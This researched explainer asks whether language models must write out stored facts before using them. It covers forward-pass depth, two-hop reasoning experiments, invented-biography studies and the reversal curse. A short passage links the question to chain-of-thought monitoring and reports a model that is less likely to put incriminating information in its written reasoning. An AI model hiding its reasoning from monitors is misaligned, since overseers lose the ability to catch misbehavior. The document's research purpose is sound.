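# Does a language model have to state a stored fact before it can act on it?

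## Facts in a model's weights and facts in its context

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what text comes next. It answers questions, writes code and holds conversations by making these predictions one small piece at a time. During training it also picks up many facts. A current model asked for the capital of Peru answers Lima, although nobody entered that fact in a database and the answer isn't in the text the model was given.

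A model that stores a fact in its weights may not be able to use it. Researchers have repeatedly found models that state a fact correctly when asked, fail at a task that depends on it, and succeed once they write the fact out first. Other experiments have found models that succeed without writing anything out. Researchers disagree about whether a model has to write a stored fact into its context before it can act on it, or whether the fact can shape the answer directly.

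### Weights, layers and tokens

A model can answer using a fact from its weights or from its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the largest models have many billions of them. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, the long first phase, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and the training software corrects the weights a little each time. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, and experimenters use it to teach a model new facts. The weights don't change in ordinary use.

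The context is the text a model can read while it answers: the instructions, the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model itself has written so far. A model that finished training last year has nothing in its weights about a company director who took office last week, but it can answer questions about her if the press release announcing her appointment is in the context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same invented facts either as pasted text or through fine-tuning. The model generally drew inferences more flexibly from the pasted text.

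The reason may lie partly in how the network produces text. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network turns every token in the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and another step then processes each list separately. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the context and starts again. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Nearly all leading models use this design, which is called the transformer.

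Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 cannot use what layer 30 computes, because layer 10 runs first. This limit still applies at the next token, where layer 10 can read internal results for earlier tokens, but only those produced by the layers below it. So if a network computes an intermediate result at layer 30, and the fact it needs next is stored in layer 10, the result comes too late to look up that fact.

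Writing the fact out avoids this problem. Once the model has written "1989", the number is part of the context and enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the model's written reasoning as a form of working memory, and as the only way for information to travel from later layers to earlier ones.

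How much can a model do before it has to write something? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on it. Their opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can run between two points where a person could read what it is doing. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so the chain has to fit into one forward pass. Its length grows in proportion to

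L × (log T + log D),

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the context and D the number of values the network keeps for each token. Doubling the layers roughly doubles the depth. Doubling the text adds about one step for each layer that attends to all of it, because a computer can add up T numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so finish in about log T rounds. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,662 steps at the longest context the model accepts. That is what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less of it. Writing multiplies the allowance: a model that writes a thousand tokens before its answer has run a thousand forward passes, each able to build on the ones before.

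Some newer designs let results from higher layers reach lower ones before the model produces a token. A looped transformer, or transformer with recurrent depth, does this by sending its internal results through the same layers again. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice for every token, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. According to press reports, including one in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also loops. A second round gives the model another chance to use a stored fact, but it adds much less computation than writing thousands of tokens.

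### Hops and unwritten steps

Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A no-CoT answer is one that the model must give without writing any reasoning first. Many safety researchers read the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and Korbak and colleagues support this practice partly on the grounds that hard tasks require a model to reason in writing. If a stored fact can affect a model's behavior without appearing in its chain of thought, the reader may see nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is already less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

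Experiments on reasoning that a model doesn't write out mostly use questions that chain facts together. Each fact lookup is called a hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a fact as a triple (e₁, r₁, e₂), in which the relation r₁ leads from the starting item e₁ to the item e₂. A two-hop question joins two facts, (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃). It gives e₁ and both relations, and asks for e₃. The middle item, e₂, appears in neither the question nor the answer, and researchers call it the bridge entity. For example, in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

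Owain Evans (2026), in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, asks who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that can write freely first states that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. Once the year is in the context, naming the laureate is a one-hop question. A model told to answer immediately has to name Cela without first writing the year. If it succeeds, Evans presumes that it combined the two facts within the forward pass.

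Latent reasoning is combining facts inside the network without writing the intermediate steps. Evans uses a broader term, out-of-context reasoning, for any case in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning but the reasoning does not appear in the context, even if it happened earlier. In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk to safety researchers, Evans (2023) distinguished two ways a model might answer from premises that appeared only in separate training documents. It might recall the premises when asked and combine them then, or it might have already combined them during training and need only a single lookup. Evans argued that a chain of a hundred premises would almost certainly be too long for the first method, but that a model that had been combining them throughout training might still answer. The two methods are hard to tell apart from the model's output, since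 both give a correct answer with nothing written before it.

### What a test can show

An experimenter can run three tests with the Swift question. The first asks separately for Swift's birth year and for the 1989 laureate, which shows whether the model can state the two facts. The second puts both facts in the prompt and asks the combined question, which shows whether the model understands the question and can use the facts when they are in its context. The third asks the combined question with neither fact in the prompt and no room for written reasoning, which shows whether the model can use the facts from its weights alone. A model that passes the first two tests and fails the third knows the facts and understands the question, but the stored facts don't reach the computation that produces the answer. If the model then succeeds when allowed a chain of thought, it has used verbalized recall,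 which means it retrieved the facts from its weights and wrote them into the context before using them.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call the shortfall between stating and using the Knowing–Using Gap, and they measure it in two ways. One is a difference in accuracy at the end of training,

ΔA = A(mem) − A(gen),

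where A(mem) is the share of newly taught facts that the model can state and A(gen) is its score on questions that need those facts. The other is a delay: how much longer training has to run before the model can reliably use a fact than before it can state it. The delay matters because an experimenter who stops training as soon as the model can recite the facts may record a failure that more training would have removed.

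Whether a model can state a fact may depend on the wording of the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) observed in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a model that has learned from sentences like "The capital of X is Y" can complete that sentence and still fail when the prompt is a list entry reading "Capital of X:". A wrong answer to a direct question therefore does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. The model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, a distinction reflected in the title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026).

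Scores also have to be compared with chance level, the score a model would get by guessing. With four options, chance is 25%. With free answers, it depends on what the model has learned about the kind of answer expected. A model that has learned that every answer is one of fifty invented towns, but has no idea which, will score about 2%, and an experimenter who assumed chance was zero would mistake that for a little reasoning. Balesni and colleagues therefore compared how well their models predicted the correct answers with how well they predicted the same answers shuffled among the questions. If the two are equal, the model has learned what an answer looks like but nothing about which answer goes with which question. Lampinen and colleagues instead tested their model before it had seen any of the invented facts. If it had scored well above chance, the questions would have been giving the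 answers away.

A model can get a two-hop question right without making two hops, so a score above chance can mislead. Balesni and colleagues call these cases "spurious successes". The full answer may have appeared in the pretraining text, on a trivia page for instance, so that the model needs only one lookup. Half the question may also be enough. Many pages about the song Imagine mention Yoko Ono, so a model could give her name without identifying the performer. These doubts are hard to remove for natural facts, the real-world facts that models learn in pretraining, because nobody can search a whole pretraining corpus for every wording of an answer. Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure, and says only that the Swift answer is "probably not memorized". Researchers usually avoid the problem by inventing synthetic facts and teaching them to the model, so that it cannot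 have learned them anywhere else. Dai and colleagues instead used real but obscure facts from databases, after checking that the untaught models could state very few of them.

Experiments with synthetic facts can produce what Balesni and colleagues call "spurious failures". A model sees a natural fact many times in pretraining, in different wordings and alongside other facts about the same people and places. It typically sees a synthetic fact in a short burst of fine-tuning, in sentences built from a few templates. If it then fails to combine two synthetic facts, the cause may be the way it learned them, and a model that had learned the same facts in pretraining might have done better. Synthetic facts are therefore better than natural ones for showing that a model can reason without writing, since success with them is hard to explain away, but worse for showing that it cannot.

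### Three answers to the question

One answer is that a model has to write out a stored fact before it can do more than repeat it. The argument is that a single forward pass has few steps, in a fixed order, and a written token is the only thing that every layer can process afresh. In the 2023 talk, Evans summarized what would follow if out-of-context reasoning turned out to be weak: "There's no new knowledge without the model doing explicit verbal reasoning." One clean case of a model combining two separately learned facts without writing would refute the strict form of the claim. A milder form allows short combinations without writing and requires writing only for long ones.

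Others think that writing out a fact helps a model use it but is not required. They hold that the network can look up a fact and pass it on internally, and that a chain of thought adds more steps and more chances to find the right fact. They expect the gap between answers with and without a chain of thought to depend on the model, the facts and how the model learned them, and perhaps to shrink as models improve. They disagree with the milder form of the first answer mainly about how many hops fit into a forward pass.

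The remaining answer is that the model does not need to look up the fact at all. Training changes the same weights that produce a model's behavior, so a model that has read many descriptions of how a character acts might begin to act that way without retrieving any description, either in its output or internally. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported that models can use information they inferred from their training data, with no chain of thought and no examples in the context. That result does not show whether the models looked the information up internally. Correct answers to two-hop questions cannot show this either, because the question itself prompts a lookup. It is more informative to leave the fact unmentioned and test whether the model's behavior changes anyway.

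## Invented biographies: recalling an attribute versus using it

Much of the evidence that a model has to write out a fact before using it comes from invented biographies. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models on such biographies until the models could recite almost every detail. They then asked questions that went one small step beyond reciting, such as whether a person was born in an even month. The models often failed unless they wrote down the month first. Allen-Zhu and Li revised the paper in 2024 with larger models and more data.

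### The people and the practice questions

A program gave each of 100,000 people a unique name, then drew a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer for each of them at random. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is the city of the employer's headquarters. Because the program drew the first five independently, a model cannot predict someone's major from her university or birthplace and must have learned it from her biography.

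Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute. Anya Briar Forger's gives, in order, her birth date (October 2, 1996), childhood home (Princeton), university (MIT), field of study (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and workplace (Menlo Park). The program builds every sentence from one of about fifty templates.

The number and variety of these biographies strongly affect recall. Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) introduced the biographies and varied them by writing each person up several times from different templates, shuffling the six sentences, and replacing "she" or "he" with the full name. Models that had read one biography per person, always in the same order, later correctly answered only 9.7% of direct questions about people they had not practiced on, compared with more than 96% for models that had read five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person.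 Allen-Zhu and Li think the variation makes a model attach each fact to the person's name rather than to whatever words came before it.

The researchers tested whether models could use facts only on the well-taught models, which could state nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned these models on practice questions and answers about up to half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models had read everyone's biography but had seen no practice questions about the people in the test half.

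Only accuracy on the test half shows whether the model can use a stored birth date. A model that has practiced on "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" can store the "Yes" as one more fact about Anya, and accuracy on the practice half easily reaches 100% this way. For people in the test half, the model has seen only the biography, so it has to work out the answer from the birth date. The practice half is still needed to teach the model what the question means and what an answer looks like.

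Most of the results come from a 12-layer model built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is very small by current standards. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the tests on models built like two newer families, Llama and Mistral, and with up to five million invented people.

### Part of a fact

The simplest tests require no reasoning, only part of something the model can already recite. The clearest figures are in the slides for *Physics of Language Models*. Fine-tuned models gave test people's full birth dates correctly 100% of the time, but were right 20% of the time when asked for just the year. Models that had to name a person's employer and then its city were right in 98% of cases, compared with 5% for models that had to name the city first.

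The order of words in training accounts for both results. In every biography the year comes after the month and day, so the model learns to predict "1996" with "October 2," already in its context and never has to predict the year directly from the name. The city result appears when the biographies always mention the company before the city, because the model can then learn the city from the company's name without linking it to the person. Once Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences so that the city sometimes came first, the models answered in either order almost perfectly. Shuffling sentences doesn't change the order within a date.

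Allen-Zhu and Li call this preliminary evidence that models need a chain of thought, and it is no stronger than that. A guess among the 200 possible birth years would be right about 0.5% of the time, so being right 20% of the time means the models did reach the year directly for many people. The results do establish that a model can store a fact as the continuation of a particular stretch of text, and may then need that text in its context to retrieve the fact.

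### Classification, comparison and the hint

Two of the four tasks require the model to use the attribute. In the classification task, it determines whether a person's birth month is even or odd, or finds the remainder when the month's number is divided by 6. In the comparison task, it determines which of two people has a birth month later in the year, and by how many months.

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, with Computer Science at 0, Communications at 28 and Music at 99. No text on the internet contains these scores, and the models could learn them only from the practice questions. Each major turns up many times because the practice half includes thousands of people.

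In the central experiment, half of the practice answers, chosen at random, give the attribute in plain English before the result. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a hint. With a hint, the answer to the question about Anya's birth month is "October" and then "Yes". If the question is how much luckier Anya's major is than that of Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, who studied Music, the answer names Communications and Music and then gives −71, which is 28 minus 99. The other half of the practice answers give only the result.

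At test time, the question never contains the attribute. A special marker determines whether the model answers immediately or first writes a hint, which is a single-step chain of thought stating the attribute it recalls, so the same model can be tested both ways. A separate group of models is trained without hints.

This table shows accuracy on the test half for the small GPT-2 model:

| Question | People in practice | Chance | No hints in practice or test | Hints in practice, none in test | Hints in practice and test |
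|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month even or odd | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Birth month even or odd | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose major is luckier | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

When the model writes the attribute first, how well it does depends mostly on whether it writes the right one. Allen-Zhu and Li check this with a short calculation. After practice on 10,000 people, the model writes the correct birth month 91.0% of the time. Suppose that it then always answers correctly, and that in the remaining 9.0% of cases it has an even chance of being right by luck. Its accuracy should be

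91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5%,

and the measured figure is 94.2%. The same reasoning works for the difference between two birth months, where the model has to recall both. With 78.1% recall per person, both months are right in about 61% of pairs. Lucky guesses in the rest bring the prediction to 64.2%, against a measured 61.5%.

The calculation overestimates accuracy on the difference between majors when practice is short. After practice on 10,000 people, the model names 82.5% of majors correctly, so it should get about 68% of the differences right, but it gets only 21.6%. It recalls the majors but has not yet learned to subtract their invented scores, which involves 10,000 possible pairs. Some of the difficulty in these tasks is therefore unrelated to stored facts. This extra difficulty is gone after practice on 50,000 people, when the model names 99.3% of majors correctly and scores 98.4% on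 the differences, close to the predicted 98.6%. When the same model has to answer immediately, it scores 1.2%.

### Hard or impossible?

The slides describe using stored knowledge without a chain of thought as "impossible", with the word in quotation marks, and give a score of 50% on the even-month question, which is chance. Lower on the same slide, they add that high accuracy without a chain of thought takes an extremely large amount of fine-tuning data.

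The paper's tables support the qualification. Accuracy on the even-month question without hints rises from 60.4% after practice on 2,500 people to 67.3% at 5,000, 75.9% at 10,000, 86.4% at 25,000 and 95.3% at 50,000. All scores are for people the model had never practiced questions about. A model that scores 95.3% is taking the birth month from its weights and working out whether it is even, without writing anything in between. That is enough to refute the claim that a stored fact must appear in the text before a model can use it.

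The model learns the month task inefficiently. There are only twelve months to sort into two groups, so a dozen or so well-chosen examples ought to be enough, but the model needs tens of thousands. Deciding whose birth month comes later takes even more examples. With 50,000 people, the model reaches 85.6% accuracy on that task without hints and 99.0% with them.

Majors are much harder. After training on 50,000 people, the model correctly picks the luckier of two majors 53.9% of the time, while always giving the more common answer scores 50.5%. Without a hint, it gives the correct luckiness score for 91.7% of test people, but the correct remainder after dividing that score by 5 for only 31.6%, against a chance level of 20%. So the model can give Anya's score, 28, but usually not the remainder, 3. Allen-Zhu and Li treat giving the score as rephrasing, since 28 is only another name for Communications.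 The remainder requires a further step after the lookup, and the model usually fails when it has to do both without writing anything down first, which helps explain its poor results on comparing majors.

They then tried for a stronger negative result, with a Mistral-style model 5.5 times larger, five million invented people and practice questions about up to 2.5 million of them. Their text describes the ranking of majors as barely better than guessing even at that size, but their table shows accuracy without hints rising from 51.4% at 50,000 people to 56.1% at 500,000, 63.8% at a million and 69.7% at 2.5 million. The last figure is about two fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score. A model that had first practiced reciting the attributes reached 73.0%. Only accuracy on the subtraction of majors stayed low, at 1.2% for the ordinary model and 3.8% for the one with recitation practice.

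More training may also work where more data doesn't. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) noted that even GPT-4 compared attributes poorly. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them, and kept training long after the models had fitted the training data perfectly. Some networks start to answer new questions correctly only during this extra training, a phenomenon called grokking. On two-hop questions, the model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps and was then right on at most 9.2% of new combinations. After around fifty times as many steps, it was almost always right.

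Their hardest test used facts that the model had seen only on their own and never as part of a conclusion, like the facts about Allen-Zhu and Li's test people. The model never learned to chain two such facts, even after two million steps, but it did learn to compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned for 50,000 steps, and a longer run might have raised their comparison scores too.

Two things weaken this rebuttal. Wang and colleagues included many conclusions in the training data from the start, and in their chaining experiments the ratio of conclusions to basic facts largely determined how fast the model learned. Real pretraining text contains proportionally fewer conclusions. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also reports that a model trained this long may not apply its skill to new facts as expected, even if it is a looped transformer.

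### Why practice with hints does not carry over

Learning to write "October" and then "Yes" barely improves a model's ability to say "Yes" directly. The table's two columns for tests without hints differ by a few points at most: 75.9% against 80.3% for the month question at 10,000 people, and 53.9% against 55.0% for ranking majors. Practice in reciting attributes doesn't help much either. Models that had first learned to answer direct questions about every attribute scored 96.3% on the month question at 50,000 people, against 95.3% for models without that practice, and 53.6% against 53.9% on ranking majors.

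This is less surprising because training corrects the weights separately at each token. In the practice answer "October. Yes.", the correction at "October" strengthens the path from Anya's name to her birth month. At "Yes", the month is already in the context, so the correction strengthens a path from the written word "October" to "Yes". Neither correction pushes the network to go from the name to the month to "Yes" in one forward pass. Only the practice answers without hints do that, and the network learns the skill from them as slowly as before.

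How models store facts may be a further reason. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model keeps one copy of a fact and uses it for every kind of question. They put real facts, such as capitals and official languages, into six formats, including an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. The developers of the OLMo models publish snapshots saved throughout training, so Elhelo and colleagues could see when each fact first became available in each format. If the model kept a single copy, a fact it could retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it had already mastered. The fact was unavailable in the other format in 47.9% of the cases they could test with a 7-billion-weight model, and in 50.3% with a 32-billion-weight model.

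Transfer also depended on the format in which a fact first appeared. Facts usually spread to other formats when the first one required the model to produce the answer itself, but often didn't when it only had to choose among options. For most target formats, 3% to 42% of the facts that first appeared as a choice among options transferred on time, compared with 40% to 90% of facts the model could already produce.

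Elhelo and colleagues then searched for small sets of internal units that a model needs for one fact in one format, and switched those units off. In a representative case, accuracy on that fact in that format fell by between 29% and 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by 8% or less. In one of the models, switching off a fact's units for the format of the question cut the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but cut the accuracy of answers with a chain of thought by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the units for some other format reduced accuracy more with a chain of thought than with direct answers. A model that writes out its reasoning apparently uses copies of a fact that it does not use when it answers directly.

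This fits the biography results. If practice in reciting a birth month strengthens the units for reciting it, a question about whether the month is even may draw on different units. This link is an inference, since Elhelo and colleagues varied the form of the question and did not ask for calculations. They also used well-known facts, and about half of the pairs they tested did transfer on time, so models do not store a separate copy of a fact for every form of question.

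### GPT-4 and the models after it

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 their questions, between June and September 2023, using 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 could give the birth dates of 99% of these people. When told to reply only yes or no to whether someone was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. Asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right for 81.6% of pairs drawn from the whole group, 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would have scored 54.5%. When it wrote the dates first, it could answer correctly.

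Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the decline across those three figures reflects how many relevant examples GPT-4 had seen. A simpler possible explanation is that people born within ten years of each other are harder to put in order than people born a century apart, so a model with only rough information about when people lived would show much the same decline. The results are also for a model that is now three years old, and Allen-Zhu and Li offered them only as illustration.

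In the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) reported that GPT-4o and the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 still failed on such questions on October 1, 2024. They added that the same counterexamples held for Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. They suggested that the weakness might be inherent in generative language models and "not easily overcome by scaling", and proposed using the questions to tell people from machines. For the newer models, though, they gave only examples of questions the models got wrong, without measuring accuracy over thousands of questions as they had for GPT-4.

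The closest thing to an independent retest is *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten open models, with about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to compare pairs of real things on ten attributes, such as the length of rivers, the height of mountains and the population of cities. They also asked each model for the numbers themselves, so they could compare its choices with the ones its own numbers implied.

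The models would have given better answers throughout if they had gone by their own numbers, so they had knowledge that they were not using. Much of the time they followed surface cues instead, most strongly the order of the names in the question. One model with 1.7 billion weights was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favored. Fame had a smaller effect, and the models tended to pick the better-known item as the larger one. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula using only such cues predicted the model's choice better than the model's own numbers did.

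The scaling result goes against Allen-Zhu and Li. Larger models made more accurate comparisons, but the numbers they gave did not steadily improve. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 gave better numbers than much larger models but were worse at comparing. The largest models tended to rely on their numbers when the numbers were good or the gap between them was wide, while the smallest showed hardly any such pattern. So size seems to have improved the use of stored facts more than the facts themselves. Thirty-two billion weights is still small beside the leading commercial models, which have since answered sums of two stored facts without writing out any steps first, in tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A permanent barrier therefore looks unlikely, and the evidence fits better with a skill that models acquire slowly and unevenly.

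Lehmann and colleagues also found that models do not always use what they write. When the Qwen3 models could reason for up to 1,024 tokens, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. The share of answers that matched the models' own numbers rose by about as much, but remained well short of 100%. In a sample of the reasoning, the models had often settled on an answer first and then produced numbers that justified it. Allen-Zhu and Li's hints worked better because the attribute always came before the answer, and because the model had practiced answering in that order thousands of times.

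### Inverse search and the reversal curse

The fourth task gives attributes from a biography and asks for the person's name, rather than giving the name and asking for an attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li used ten such questions. The easiest lists all six of a person's attributes and asks only for the first name.

The models scored close to zero on all the inverse questions, regardless of which of the sixteen variations of the biographies they had read and whether the practice questions came during pretraining or afterward. Practicing inverse questions about half of the people did not help with the other half. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the first mention of the name. In the same month, Lukas Berglund and colleagues also reported that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and named this failure the reversal curse.

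*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem more carefully than that shorthand does. If training presents a fact as A, relation R, B, then the reversed question must use the inverse relation to get from B to A, not just swap the two names. If the original fact doesn't determine the answer to the reversed question, failing to answer it is not evidence of the reversal curse. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's ten questions have this weakness. Their 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date alone often fits several people. They acknowledge this, and the question listing all six attributes largely avoids it.

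Writing out an intermediate fact helps with the other tasks but not with inverse search. A model that can't immediately answer whether Anya was born in an even month can write "October" and work from that. A model asked who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton has nothing useful to write first, because the missing item is the name, which it can't retrieve. Its training required it to predict dates and cities from names, never the reverse.

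Commercial models showed the same asymmetry. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time. It supplied the missing last character of common four-character Chinese idioms in 90.6% of cases and the missing first character in 17.6%. It could name someone with a Wikipedia biography from their birth date, birthplace and occupation 42% of the time, probably because the web often states such facts in both directions.

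Writing out intermediate steps does help when the training text provides an indirect route to the answer. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. Bible texts online put verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model has seen text that goes from number to verse and from verse to number. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents. They also suggest rewriting training texts in reverse order and giving models a search tool.

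They concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and blamed training that always runs from left to right. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, disagree, and support their case with a proof and an experiment. The proof concerns a transformer with a single layer, whose scores for the next word are

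½ W (s + r),

where s is the list of numbers that stands for the name in the question, r the list for the relation, such as "husband of", and W a grid of weights that training adjusts. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob puts weight on the link in W from Alice to Bob. The reversed question needs a link from Bob to Alice, and training on husbands alone leaves all such links at zero. Every possible wife then gets the same score, and the model can only guess.

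Ma and colleagues add sentences that connect a name with itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences force W to link each name to itself, though they contain no information about who is married to whom. Training tends toward the simplest grid that fits all the training data, with simplicity measured by the nuclear norm. Ma and colleagues prove that the simplest grid containing both the self-links and the links from wives to husbands also contains the links from husbands to wives. The proof assumes that the list for "wife of" is the exact negative of the list for "husband of", which is only roughly true in real models.

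Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on 100 invented couples. When trained only on the facts about husbands, the model never named the right wife. With the added sentences, it did so about 50% of the time. These sentences had to take the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", because the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and each fact about a husband had to be repeated six times. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a single token, but only 10% when names were three tokens long. Early in training, the model also tended to learn a wrong shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. So a model that writes from left to right can learn to reverse a fact without having read the reversed fact, but the method is sensitive to these details, and they tested it on far fewer people than the biographies contain.

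The successful recipe may work because sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" make the model predict Alice's name, which the original facts never require. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two other training methods that reduce the reversal curse, both of which hide words and make the model fill them in. On four sets of reversal questions, success depended on training the model to predict the item a fact starts from. Diffusion language models, which learn by restoring blanked-out words anywhere in a text, get this kind of practice by default, and they also show less of the reversal curse. Even in the models that succeeded, Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of a single stored fact that could be read from either end, and their measurements fit better with two separate entries, one for each direction.

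## Invented couples: combining two facts learned apart

The tests with invented biographies require a model to retrieve one fact and do something small with it. Two-hop questions are harder because the model has to find one fact before it can tell which other fact it needs. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, tested this on chat models, including GPT-4o. They taught the models that Russ is married to Hay and, in separate texts, that Hay was born in Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could state both facts, and they usually answered correctly if they could write "Hay" before answering. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than guessing.

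Other researchers soon adopted the name "two-hop curse", but Balesni, Korbak and Evans later dropped it. They added an experiment in which a model did combine two separately learned facts without writing anything before its answer, and renamed the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

The data consist of 693 invented triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the town where the spouse was born. Balesni and colleagues chose names that are single tokens for Llama 3, such as "Showing" for a town, so one prediction is enough to tell whether the model's answer is right.

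For 450 of the triplets, the models trained on the question about the marriage, the question about the birthplace, and the combined question with two kinds of answer, one that passes through the spouse's name and one that gives only the town. For the other 243 triplets, they trained on only the two single-fact questions. Templates reworded every question and answer 30 times, which makes 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples. The 450 triplets were there to teach the models to combine any two facts, and the other 243 tested whether they could do so for couples whose combined question they hadn't seen.

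The researchers fine-tuned four models on this material: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. At test time, each prompt began with 20 worked examples. For the immediate answers, the researchers instructed the models to write only the answer and rejected any reply that included the spouse's name.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and each answered most of the combined questions about the test couples when it could write out the steps. GPT-4o did worse at this than its smaller version, which the researchers tentatively attribute to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance, and Llama's average accuracy over three runs was zero.

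A model with zero accuracy could still have a weak ability, so Balesni and colleagues also looked at the loss for the two open models, where they could measure it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. If a model that spread its guesses evenly over 200 towns learned just enough to double the probability of the right one, it would still almost never name that town, but its loss would fall by log 2, or about 0.7. Throughout training, the loss on the right towns stayed almost identical to the loss on the same towns shuffled among the questions, so the models had not learned even a slight preference for the right towns.

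Llama's immediate answers stayed at chance when the researchers removed the written-out answers from its training data, and also when they removed all the combined questions. Both changes made it worse at answering with a chain of thought.

### Two attempted repairs

One suspected cause was the order of the layers. The network has to retrieve "Hay" in a lower layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace, and fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that order.

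Bad ordering alone, however, would produce a much milder failure than the models' score of zero. If each fact sits at a random layer, the marriage lies below the birthplace about half the time, and the model should get about 50% of the questions right. Balesni and colleagues treat 50% as a minimum, because a network may store a fact in more than one place. With two copies of each fact at random layers, the lookup fails only when both copies of the birthplace lie below both copies of the marriage. That is one of six equally likely arrangements, so accuracy should be about 83%.

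The researchers tested the idea directly anyway. They taught Llama the marriages by training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces by training only layers 12 to 24, and then the combined questions by training every layer. They went through these stages twice so that later training would not erase what the model had learned earlier. For comparison, they put another copy through the same stages, training all layers throughout. Training in stages made the models worse at recalling single facts and at answering with a chain of thought, which weakens the test a little, since a model can't combine facts it has lost. But the models still recalled many facts, and putting the facts in the right order of layers lowered the loss on the combined questions only slightly, to a level still close to chance.

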